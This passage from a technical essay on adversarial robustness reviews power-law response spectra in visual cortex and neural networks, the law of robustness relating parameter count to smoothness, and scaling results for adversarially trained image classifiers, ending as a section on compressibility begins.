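A model from Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, makes the link between slope and sensitivity easy to calculate. The input is the angle $\theta$ of a line, and the population responds with pairs of waves, $n^{-\alpha/2}\cos n\theta$ and $n^{-\alpha/2}\sin n\theta$, for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Waves with a small $n$ encode the rough angle, and waves with a large $n$ encode fine differences. A wave that oscillates $n$ times as fast also changes $n$ times as much when the line turns slightly, so the squared sensitivity of the population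 is

$$\sum_n n^2 \cdot n^{-\alpha} = \sum_n n^{2-\alpha}.$$

With infinitely many waves, this sum is finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than 3.

Suppose the total response always has length 1. With a flat spectrum, the response changes by 58 units per radian for 100 pairs of waves and by 578 for 1,000 pairs. With $\alpha = 4$, it changes by about 1.2 units per radian for either number of pairs. But 92% of the variance is then in the slowest pair, so a little noise in the neurons would hide fine differences in angle.

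Pictures vary in many ways, not just one. If the input has $d$ dimensions, the number of waves up to a given frequency grows as the $d$th power of that frequency, so the $n$th direction has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$. Its contribution to the sum is then about $n^{2/d-\alpha}$, and the sum is finite only if

$$\alpha > 1 + \frac{2}{d}.$$

For natural pictures $d$ is large, so the boundary is close to 1.

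### The spectrum of mouse visual cortex

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Carsen Stringer and colleagues compared this boundary with the activity of real neurons. They used two-photon imaging, which detects active neurons by their fluorescence, to record about 10,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of awake mice. The mice saw 2,800 natural pictures, each at least twice. Neurons' responses vary partly for reasons unrelated to the picture, so the researchers counted only the variation that recurred when a picture was repeated.

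The variance fell roughly as $1/n$, even after Stringer and colleagues processed the pictures to remove the power law found in natural images. They also proved that the spectrum of a smooth code must fall faster than a power law with the boundary exponent. They concluded that the mouse's code is about as high-dimensional as it can be while remaining smooth.

According to Stringer and colleagues, a population of neurons is most efficient when its responses are high-dimensional and uncorrelated, and most robust when they are lower-dimensional and correlated. This gives the argument for redundancy some theoretical support. But the redundancy here consists of neurons that vary together, which isn't the same as having many separate cues.

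The theorem's condition is also necessary for smoothness but not sufficient. For example, a single neuron that fires whenever the average brightness of a picture exceeds one half has a response that varies along only one dimension, so no spectrum could be steeper. Yet when the brightness is close to one half, a tiny change can switch the neuron on or off. The theorem also concerns populations of unlimited size, whereas a finite ReLU network always has a finite Lipschitz constant, whatever its spectrum, so the condition can't distinguish robust networks from fragile ones.

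### Doubts about the $1/n$ law

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, dispute Stringer's measurement. Stringer's method finds the directions in which signal and noise together vary most, which may not be those in which the signal varies most. When they simulated data with known exponents, the method estimated slopes that were too shallow.

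A reanalysis of the seven original recordings with a different method found a broken power law. Variance declines slowly over the first ten directions, with an exponent of about 0.5, and faster over the rest, with an exponent of about 1.2. The first ten directions hold about 30% of the variance. The cortex therefore isn't at the boundary, and its code may be smoother than the theory requires.

The reanalysis also shows how much a claim about dimensionality depends on the measure. The participation ratio was 1.68 times what a $1/n$ law would give, because the variances of the first ten directions are more nearly equal than under that law. But 357 directions accounted for 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under a $1/n$ law. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the code as substantially lower-dimensional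 than earlier work had suggested.

*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* notes that the number of dimensions in the original data rose with the number of pictures, from about 30 for sets of 32 pictures to about 1,000 for the set of 2,800. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports power-law variance across nearly four orders of magnitude, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the visual cortex compresses pictures into a few dimensions.

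Tatsukawa and Teramae accept the $1/n$ law but question the reason for it. They calculated the Fisher information of their wave model, which measures how precisely the best possible decoder could estimate the input from noisy responses. For a one-dimensional input and infinitely many neurons, it is

$$I(\alpha) = \frac{\zeta(\alpha-2)}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2\,\zeta(\alpha-2)},$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the noise in the neurons, $\sigma_1$ is the noise in the input, and $\zeta(x)$ is the sum of $n^{-x}$ over all $n$. At or below the boundary exponent of 3, $\zeta(\alpha - 2)$ is infinite and the information equals its maximum, $1/\sigma_1^2$. If both kinds of noise have a strength of 0.01, the maximum is 10,000, and at $\alpha = 4$ the information has fallen to about 6,200. So a code that isn't smooth loses nothing, because the decoder can concentrate on the slow waves and give little weight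 to the fast ones.

A flatter spectrum requires more neural activity. The boundary exponent therefore requires the least activity of any exponent that keeps all the information, and Tatsukawa and Teramae propose that the cortex uses it to save energy. On this account, a $1/n$ code looks wasteful if we count unused dimensions, but it uses energy efficiently. The calculation assumes random noise and an ideal decoder, though. An attacker would benefit from a decoder that relies on the fast waves, and ordinary training may well produce one.

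### Giving networks a $1/n$ spectrum

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, tested the causal claim by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows as a layer's variances, from the tenth direction onward, depart from a $1/n$ law. They trained networks only on unattacked MNIST digits, then attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method and 40 steps of projected gradient descent.

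| Network | Layers with the penalty | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | That layer | Increase |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | Last layer only | No effect |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | All layers | Increase |
| Convolutional, three hidden layers | Last layer only | Increase |
| Convolutional, three hidden layers | All layers | Increase, about as large as for the last layer only |

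In another experiment, Nassar and colleagues whitened the middle layer of the fully connected network. Whitening rescales a layer's activity so that every direction has the same variance, which makes the spectrum flat. The network became more fragile, and a $1/n$ penalty on the last layer did not fix this, probably because whitening amplifies weak directions. If one direction varies a hundredth as much as the strongest, whitening enlarges it a hundredfold relative to the strongest, along with any perturbation in that direction. A later layer may be unable to separate the enlarged perturbation from the signal.

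The whitening result fits the smoothness theory, but the main result fits it less well. In the network with one hidden layer, the penalty spread the variance over many more dimensions than ordinary training did. The ordinary network's spectrum was therefore presumably steeper than $1/n$ already, and the network became more robust when its spectrum became flatter. If smoothness were the whole explanation, it should have become less robust. The network may have become more robust because the penalty made it use cues that it would otherwise have neglected, as the case for redundancy predicts.

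Nassar and colleagues also found that a $1/n$ spectrum isn't necessary for robustness. They trained other networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which directly discourages sensitivity to small changes. These networks were more robust to attack than the ones with the spectral penalty, even though their spectra did not follow $1/n$. On pictures with random noise, the gap narrowed, and the convolutional networks with the spectral penalty did better.

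All this evidence comes from small networks and handwritten digits. The attacks were also not designed to defeat this defence, so stronger ones might reduce the gains. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022) imposes a range of exponents on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and questions whether an exponent near 1 is best. It suggests that brains may benefit from higher-dimensional codes than these networks do, because brains handle more varied pictures and tasks.

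### Do robust networks come to resemble the cortex?

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, measured the spectra of networks that already differed in robustness, using about 2,800 ImageNet photographs. In both a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18, the adversarially trained version had a steeper spectrum than the ordinary one at every layer. The robust networks' exponents were still well below 1, while recordings from macaque visual cortex gave an exponent near 1. The macaque figure is uncertain because it comes from only 166 neurons and was estimated with the method that Pospisil and Pillow criticise.

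Across 40 networks, the exponent was a poor guide to robustness. Its correlation with accuracy under attack was 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation, and this correlation depended on the method for choosing which layer to measure. Accuracy under attack correlated much more strongly, at 0.77, with how well a network predicted the responses of macaque neurons.

Kong and colleagues suggest that fine detail explains the difference in slope. They showed the networks 1,000 striped patches that varied in orientation, position and stripe width. Many units in the ordinary networks responded most strongly to the finest stripes. The robust networks had fewer such units, though still more than the macaque cortex. A network that encodes less fine detail has less variance in its weaker directions, so its spectrum is steeper. This suggests that the robust networks became more robust partly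 by giving up fragile cues, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, and not only by adding new ones.

Robustness went with a flatter spectrum in Nassar's digit networks and a steeper one in Kong's photograph networks. Both spectra moved towards $1/n$, because the digit networks started out using too few dimensions and the photograph networks too many. The best slope may lie in between, but it is unlikely to be the same for all networks, because the correlation across 40 of them was weak.

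Exponents from different studies are also hard to compare. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) warns that the slope depends on which directions the researcher includes in the fit. Kong and colleagues found that their robust networks still had steeper spectra than the ordinary ones when they changed the range of directions, so that comparison is fairly reliable, but the gap between networks and cortex is less certain.

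*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) found broken power laws in artificial networks too. In networks with three hidden layers, ordinary end-to-end training left more variance in the weakest directions than an alternative method called GAL did. The paper attributes the ordinary networks' weaker robustness to the slow decline in variance across these directions.

The last layer can behave differently. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, adversarial training increased its dimensionality. Stevinson and colleagues' experiment with weight decay suggests that lower dimensionality doesn't always make a layer more robust. Removing directions that carry fragile detail may help the network, but squeezing the classes together may harm it.

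### Dimensions among pictures

Salvatore and colleagues measured dimension in the space of pictures instead of neurons. They studied a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, the set of inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class. Among CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional manifolds. ImageNet classifiers showed the same pattern. Even in the most robust models, the manifolds had a participation ratio (a measure of effective dimension) of about 250, compared with about 10 for natural pictures.

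This result could equally well be evidence that robust networks use more cues or that they use fewer. Each cue that a network requires before it classifies an image as a panda with high confidence rules out some inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Requiring one of them to be close to a fixed number would leave 3,071 free to vary, and requiring this of a hundred would leave 2,972. By this reasoning, networks with large manifolds check too little, and an attacker can exploit whatever they leave unchecked. The correlation is compatible with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

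### Two ways to absorb a perturbation

Dapello, Feather and colleagues found in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* that robust networks can have quite different geometries. They took 100 ImageNet pictures and made 50 attacked versions of each, changing every pixel by at most 8/255. A network's responses to the 50 versions of one picture form a small cloud, and the researchers measured how the cloud's width changed from layer to layer.

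The cloud grew as it passed through an ordinary ResNet50. It stayed about the same width in an adversarially trained one, so small changes to the picture remained small in later layers.

The researchers also tested networks whose first layers imitate primate visual cortex, including its random variability. In these networks the cloud expanded, and the clouds of different pictures became entangled where the noise was added. The networks still resisted weak attacks because the noise also spread out the responses to an unaltered picture. A weak attack therefore produced a response that the clean picture might also have produced, and the later layers had learned to handle such responses. Noise also makes different pictures harder to tell apart, which explains why these networks lose some accuracy on clean inputs.

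This protection may conflict with repeated coding. If a hundred neurons carry the same signal with independent noise, their average has a tenth of the noise of a single neuron. A perturbation that shifts all hundred equally shifts the average by the same amount, so it stands out more clearly than it would in one neuron. Mouse visual cortex appears to average this way. Pospisil and Pillow found that the ten largest directions had a signal-to-noise ratio at least 4.9 times that of the average neuron. Such repetition makes a noisy population easier to read, but it would also remove some of the overlap that hides weak attacks.

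### Repetition across neurons and layers

Diffused redundancy, meaning that a random subset of a layer's neurons can replace the whole layer, is closely related to the slope of the spectrum. Nanda and colleagues trained simple classifiers on random subsets of a layer's neurons and on the same number of its largest principal directions. The two kinds of classifier performed about equally well once the subset contained more than about a fifth of the neurons. The neurons outside the subset mostly repeat the layer's main directions, as they would if the spectrum were steep.

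How redundant a layer looks depends on the task. With an ordinary ResNet50, Nanda and colleagues could discard 90% of the last layer's neurons and keep 90% of the full layer's performance on CIFAR-10. They could discard only 20% for the same relative performance on a task with 102 kinds of flower. The adversarially trained ResNet50 was more redundant than the ordinary one on all four tasks they tried.

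Layers can also repeat one another. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) compared every pair of layers in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet. In ordinary networks, the layers formed blocks, with high similarity only within each block. In adversarially trained networks, these blocks almost disappeared, and layers far apart became similar. Training against larger perturbations or using narrower networks strengthened the effect.

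Cianfarani and colleagues interpret this as a lack of specialisation. They suggest that adversarial training makes the task harder, so the same network has less capacity relative to the task. On that view, the repetition between layers results from limited capacity and is not a source of robustness.

They also compared each layer's responses to clean and attacked pictures. In ordinary networks, the responses were similar for about the first third of the layers, then diverged until they had almost nothing in common at the end. In robust networks, the responses were nearly identical at every layer, according to the similarity measure.

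Both groups measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions with a $1/n$ spectrum, and we keep only the ten with the largest variance. The CKA between the original and reduced layers is 0.97. If the spectrum were flat, it would be 0.32. High similarity between neurons or layers may therefore reflect only a few dominant directions, and many weaker cues could still differ.

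Those weaker cues can matter even on clean data. When Nanda and colleagues removed neurons, accuracy dropped mainly on a few classes, so neurons that looked unnecessary on average were important for some images.

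## How much capacity robustness needs

Most modern networks have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data, so the neurons that look unnecessary on ordinary pictures are part of a larger apparent surplus. Usually $n$ parameters are enough to satisfy $n$ equations, so about 60,000 parameters should be enough to match 60,000 labels. Researchers call a network with many more parameters than that overparameterised.

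*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a reason why robust networks need extra capacity. It proves that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about $d$ times as many parameters as merely fitting it, where $d$ is the input dimension. A smaller network can still match the labels, but only with a large Lipschitz constant, which means that a small change in the input can change the output a lot.

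### The law of robustness

Suppose a network $f$ with $p$ parameters learns from $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$ between −1 and 1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Small changes to the parameters change the output only slightly, and the parameters are not extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes almost the same value on nearly all of them. A mixture of a few such distributions, such as one per class, also qualifies.
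- The labels are noisy. Even the best possible predictor would have an average squared error of $\sigma^2 > 0$ on new data.

With high probability, every such network whose average squared error on the training data is at most $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$ then satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A training error below the noise level $\sigma^2$ means the network has memorised some of the noise. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If the labels are −1 and 1 and 3.3% of them are flipped at random, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.13, so a network with a training error of 0.05 has memorised some of the noise.

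Isoperimetry is common in high dimensions. For example, one coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 can be anything from −1 to 1, but in 784 dimensions it is typically only about 0.04 from zero. A smooth function therefore has trouble giving very different answers to many random points, and the proof builds on this. In the simplest case, where the labels are coin flips, it goes as follows:

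1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before looking at the data. By isoperimetry, its values cluster tightly around their average.
2. To fit the data, the function must equal 1 on about half the points and −1 on the rest. Its average can't be close to both, so for at least one of the labels, the chance of a match at a random point is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
3. The points are independent, so the chance that this function fits all $n$ of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
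4. Training can choose among many functions. Rounding each of the $p$ parameters to a fine grid leaves roughly $e^p$ of them, ignoring logarithmic factors. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them fits is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$.
5. This is negligible unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, so $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

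Bubeck and Sellke work mainly with squared error, but image classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss that compares predicted probabilities with the correct class. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to cross-entropy and to networks with several outputs.

The law is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are at least 1 apart, so a designer can place a smooth bump on each training point. Each bump's height equals the point's label, and the bump fades to zero before it reaches any other training point. A bump takes $d$ numbers for its position and one for its height, so $n$ bumps take $n(d+1)$ parameters. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first reduces this number, but it brings the points closer together, so the bumps have to be steeper.

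This construction uses a lot of capacity but has no redundancy of the majority-vote kind. Each bump stores a single example, and no other bump can replace it. So the law gives a good reason for networks to look oversized, but it doesn't imply they need overlapping cues.

### From theory to digits and photographs

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues, who adversarially trained networks of different sizes on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

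MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than that. Published estimates put their effective dimension slightly above 10. If it is 15, then $nd$ is 900,000. Ignoring constants and the factor $\epsilon/\sigma$, the Lipschitz constant must be at least $\sqrt{900{,}000/100{,}000} = 3$ for a network with 100,000 parameters and at least 1 for a network with 900,000. Inputs are scaled to have a length of about 1. If a correct output is 1 and the decision boundary is at 0, the smaller network's smoothness can guarantee its answer only for changes shorter than 1/3, while the larger network's guarantee could extend to changes of length 1.

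For effective dimensions between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a smooth network needs between about 1 million and 10 million parameters. This is somewhat more than Mądry and colleagues' networks needed, but much closer than the estimate from the rule of one parameter per example. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured accuracy on new pictures when each pixel could change by a limited amount, whereas the law concerns Euclidean smoothness and error on the training data.

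Their estimate for ImageNet is even more speculative. They assume 14 million pictures and an effective dimension roughly 100 times smaller than the number of values in each picture, which is about 200,000. With a dimension of 2,000, this gives 28 billion parameters, and they settle on a range of 10 to 100 billion. ImageNet classifiers trained for robustness at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, so robust models may have been missing only because nobody had built a large enough network.

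The estimate depends heavily on both inputs. The usual ImageNet training set for robust classifiers has only about 1.28 million pictures, which would reduce the estimate from 28 billion parameters to 2.6 billion. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would reduce it further to 51 million, fewer parameters than existing robust classifiers have. They note that such dimension estimates may be too low here, because data confined to a small region can behave as if they had a higher dimension. The range from 51 million to 28 billion is too wide to determine whether current classifiers are too small.

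### Distillation doesn't escape the law

Engineers often train a large network and then distil it, meaning that they train a small network to imitate it. This might seem to give the small network the large one's smoothness without the cost, but Bubeck and Sellke show that it cannot. If at most $s$ of a network's $p$ weights are non-zero, the bound becomes roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{s\log p}},$$

so what counts is mainly the number of weights that remain, and the size of the original network enters only through its logarithm. Suppose a distilled network keeps 100,000 weights. Enlarging the original from 1 million weights to 1 billion raises $\log p$ from 13.8 to 20.7, which lowers the bound by less than a fifth. The same formula applies to a large network after pruning.

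The result holds however the small network was trained, but only if that network fits the noisy labels. A student trained on its teacher's outputs may never be exposed to the errors in the original labels, and if it doesn't reproduce them, the law doesn't limit how smooth it can be. Distillation could therefore still help by removing noise from the training data.

### Counting bends instead of parameters

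The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about two-layer networks. They proposed that a network with $m$ neurons that fits $n$ noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least $\sqrt{n/m}$, so a smooth fit needs about one neuron per example. Such a network has about $md$ parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke's theorem gives the same bound, but only for weights of limited size. Their proof covers the possible weights with a finite grid, which can't be done if the range is unlimited. Bubeck and Sellke also found three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law, so the limit is necessary for networks of that depth.

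*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the two-layer conjecture without any limit on the weights, though with a bound that is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The proof covers ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation function, for inputs drawn from a sphere or a Gaussian distribution.

The argument uses the fact that each ReLU neuron adds one bend to the network's output, because $\max(0, w^\top x + b)$ is flat on one side of the hyperplane $w^\top x + b = 0$ and sloped on the other. Near a point that lies on only one bend, every other neuron is linear, so none can cancel the change of slope there. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays between $-L$ and $L$, so no bend can change it by more than $2L$. (On a sphere, the limit includes a correction for the bend's position.) A smooth network therefore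 has only small bends, however large its weights are. Shmalo puts the grid over the bends instead of the weights, and the rest of the proof follows Bubeck and Sellke's method.

This leads to a stronger theorem, which ignores the number of neurons. If the network's output bends along $k$ distinct hyperplanes, with $k$ no larger than $n$, then

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge c\,\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{(k+1)\log\left(C(k+1)nd/\epsilon\right)}},$$

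where $c$ and $C$ are constants. Duplicate neurons do nothing to lower this bound. For example, $3\max(0, w^\top x + b)$ and $2\max(0, w^\top x + b)$ add up to a single neuron with a factor of 5, so together they make one bend.

Suppose a network with 1,000 different neurons fits 60,000 noisy examples. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, its Lipschitz constant must be at least $\sqrt{60}$, or about 7.7. Adding nine copies of every neuron gives the network 10,000 neurons but leaves the minimum at 7.7. With 10,000 different neurons, the minimum would fall to about 2.4.

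This is the clearest mathematical support so far for the distinction between copies and different parts. Copies can protect a network against the loss of a neuron, but they don't make a smooth fit easier. An engineer could merge them without changing the output, so in this setting the redundancy is wasteful.

A convolutional layer reuses weights without duplicating bends. It applies the same small filter at many positions in a picture, and because each position covers different pixels, the resulting bends lie along different hyperplanes. With $F$ filters at $S$ positions, a single layer of ReLUs can have up to $FS$ distinct bends, even though it stores only $F$ sets of weights.

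The theorem does not measure how different the bends are. Two nearly identical hyperplanes count as two, although merging them would hardly change the network's output. Distinct bends also need not respond to distinct cues. In the bump construction, most of the capacity goes into storing individual examples, and a network could have thousands of distinct bends that all respond to one brittle pattern. The proof does not extend to deep networks or smooth activation functions, so it can't be applied directly to the repetition that Nanda and colleagues found in the last layer of a ResNet50.

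### Avoiding the noise

The law doesn't apply to a network that doesn't memorise noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a huge network, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. Nakkiran's classifier of black and white pictures is a good example, because it became fragile only once it had fitted the wrong labels.

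The bound also concerns the steepest place in the input space. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, objects that a network could be extremely steep in a tiny region where no real input falls and constant everywhere else. Such a network would be robust in practice despite its huge Lipschitz constant. Dohmatob therefore measures the average steepness over random inputs, specifically the root mean square of the gradient's length.

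By that measure, width doesn't always help. Dohmatob studied two-layer networks whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second layer. When these networks memorise noisy labels, their average steepness is at least of order $\sqrt{n}$, even if they are infinitely wide. In a different simplified model of training, the bound is $\sqrt{n/k}$ for $k$ neurons, which falls as width increases. These results apply to the solutions that standard fitting methods produce, while the law of robustness applies to every setting of the weights. Some setting of a large network's weights may therefore give a smooth solution that training never finds.

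Real data also may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues dropped that assumption and proved a weaker lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any data in a bounded space. They infer that about $n$ parameters may sometimes be enough for a smooth fit, compared with $nd$ under isoperimetry. They note in support that models with about 1 million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. But a weaker lower bound only leaves open the possibility that a smaller network will work, without proving it. Bubeck and Sellke's stronger bound still holds for isoperimetric data.

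Wu and colleagues also proved that any function that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions must have a steepness of at least order $n^{1/d}$, however many parameters it has. This is because noisy examples with different labels come closer together as a bounded space fills up, so the function has to change more sharply between them. For 60,000 examples in 15 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is about 2.1, and doubling it would take 32,768 times as many examples. Wu and colleagues suggest that when there is too much data for its dimension, a smaller training set may improve robustness. In practice, larger training sets have usually made networks more robust, presumably because a network with plenty of data memorises less of the noise.

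### Smooth on old data, wrong on new data

A defender needs the right answers on attacked pictures that the network has never seen, which is called robust generalisation. Bubeck and Sellke left its connection with their law as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took it up with a simple observation. An attack of length $\rho$ can shift the output of a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ by at most $L\rho$. If the network's average squared error on clean training data is $r$, its error on attacked training data is therefore at most $(\sqrt{r} + L\rho)^2$. On new data, no predictor can have an error below $\sigma^2$, with or without an attack. The gap between new and old data under attack is thus at least

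$$\sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{r} + L\rho\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.13$, a training error of 0.05 and an attack of length $\rho = 0.05$, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has an error of at most 0.075 on attacked training data and at least 0.13 on new data. If the constant is 3, the formula no longer guarantees a gap. So a smooth network that has memorised noise will look more robust on its training data than it is. The gap has little to do with attacks in particular, because it exists even when $\rho$ is zero and is then ordinary overfitting.

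More and colleagues then used this gap to bound the Lipschitz constant and found the same order, $n^{1/d}$, as Wu and colleagues. When they considered only functions with small errors, the bound also depended on the length of the attack. The main bound applies to networks of any size, so the work doesn't show that extra parameters improve accuracy on new pictures under attack.

Extra parameters can make one simple model less robust. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) calculated the exact error of adversarially trained networks with a random, fixed first layer. The target was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the attacker could change each input by a limited Euclidean distance. An infinitely wide network had the lowest error without an attacker, but error under attack often rose as the network grew. With enough training data,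 the network with the lowest error under attack had fewer parameters than training examples.

Against strong attacks, the trained network did worse at every size than a predictor that always outputs zero. These attacks were very powerful, though, because a change of length 1 can shift the true weighted sum by as much as the sum typically varies between inputs. The random first layer also prevents the network from learning better features, and learning them may be the main advantage of size in real classifiers. Even so, the result is a counterexample to the claim that more capacity always means more robustness.

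Hassani and Javanmard question whether fitting the training data perfectly is desirable. Adversarial training is meant to produce good outputs throughout the neighbourhood of each example, which may require losing some accuracy on the examples themselves. A small network that doesn't fit the noise can have a low Lipschitz constant.

### Scaling robust classifiers

Experiments on real pictures mostly favour larger networks, but only if the training data grow with them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million computer-generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. They fitted the loss with a formula of the form

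$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. With high-quality pictures, the most efficient use of extra computing power was to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its training set. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.6%. Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million images, reached 73.7%. It has roughly 365 million parameters, estimated by adding about 49 million for 12 layers to the 316 million in a version with 12 fewer layers.

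The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however large the network and training set are. Part of the reason is that some attacks change what the picture shows. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled the best network. Assuming they would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set was 90.5%. With help from GPT-4's answers, they judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Without those pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three people are a small sample, but the result suggests that benchmarks overstate how far networks fall short. Reaching human accuracy by scale alone would still take an estimated $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

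These results don't test the law of robustness directly. Even if the effective dimension were only 10, $nd$ would be 5 billion for 500 million training pictures, over ten times the number of parameters in the best network. The law would rule out a smooth fit below the noise level for a network that small. The best network probably doesn't have one, since it gets a quarter of attacked test pictures wrong, but more training pictures still raised robust accuracy.

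When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the RobustBench ranking in July 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry was MeanSparse, a variant of the same WideResNet-94-16, with 75.3% robust accuracy. The ranking's CIFAR-10 models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the record may have stood partly because few people had submitted new ones.

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen further, although the usual budget there is smaller, at 4/255 per pixel instead of 8/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with 1 billion parameters on about 1 billion pictures from the web. To limit computation, they trained mostly on small pictures with weak attacks, then briefly on full-sized pictures with stronger ones. The network reached 71.0% robust accuracy, well above the best ImageNet model in RobustBench. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training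 with Synthetic Data* reports 71.5%, the highest figure so far, and attributes it to generated pictures and larger models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a robust vision transformer of more ordinary size at 49.7%.

| Test | Network | Parameters | Training pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 500 million | 73.7% |
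| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | not listed | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B/16 | 87 million | about 1.3 million | 49.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | about 200 million | not listed | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g | 1 billion | about 1 billion | 71.0% |

The vision transformer ViT-g has about 12 times as many parameters as ViT-B/16 and was trained on almost 800 times as many pictures, so the comparison can't show how much of the 21-point gain came from size. The larger network also did better against attacks it hadn't trained on. Wang and colleagues trained it only on per-pixel attacks, yet it beat the previous best of its kind by about 14 percentage points under a Euclidean budget. This would be expected if the network had learned cues that fail under different changes, but smoother responses to the same cues could have the same effect.

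The ViT-g has a tenth of the lowest parameter count that Bubeck and Sellke suggested for ImageNet, so its remaining errors are compatible with their forecast, but equally with a lack of suitable data or with attacks that change what a picture shows. Increasing model size also hasn't eliminated the loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet classifiers scored on average 8.5 percentage points lower on clean pictures than ordinarily trained networks with the same architecture. Robustness may take up capacity that would otherwise improve clean accuracy, but a network that stopped using predictive but brittle cues would show the same loss.

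## Compression and other efficiency pressures

Robust networks seem to need more parameters than ordinary ones, but that doesn't mean making a network more efficient makes it fragile. To test the fourth premise, that training removes apparent waste and thereby reduces robustness, researchers make a network more efficient and then attack it. They penalise it for spreading weight across many connections, delete some of its connections, or store its weights less precisely. The results depend on which method they use and how strongly they apply it.

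### How a dominant direction amplifies an attack

The best evidence of harm comes from Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They study compressibility, the degree to which a few parts of a layer carry most of its weight, so that an engineer could remove the rest. Take a list of numbers $\theta$, and let $\theta_k$ be the same list with everything except its $k$ largest entries set to zero. The list is compressible if, for a small $k$ and a small $\epsilon$,

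$$\frac{\|\theta-\theta_k\|_q}{\|\theta\|_q} \le \epsilon,$$

where $q$ fixes how to measure size ($q=1$ adds up absolute values). The definition covers two kinds of structure:

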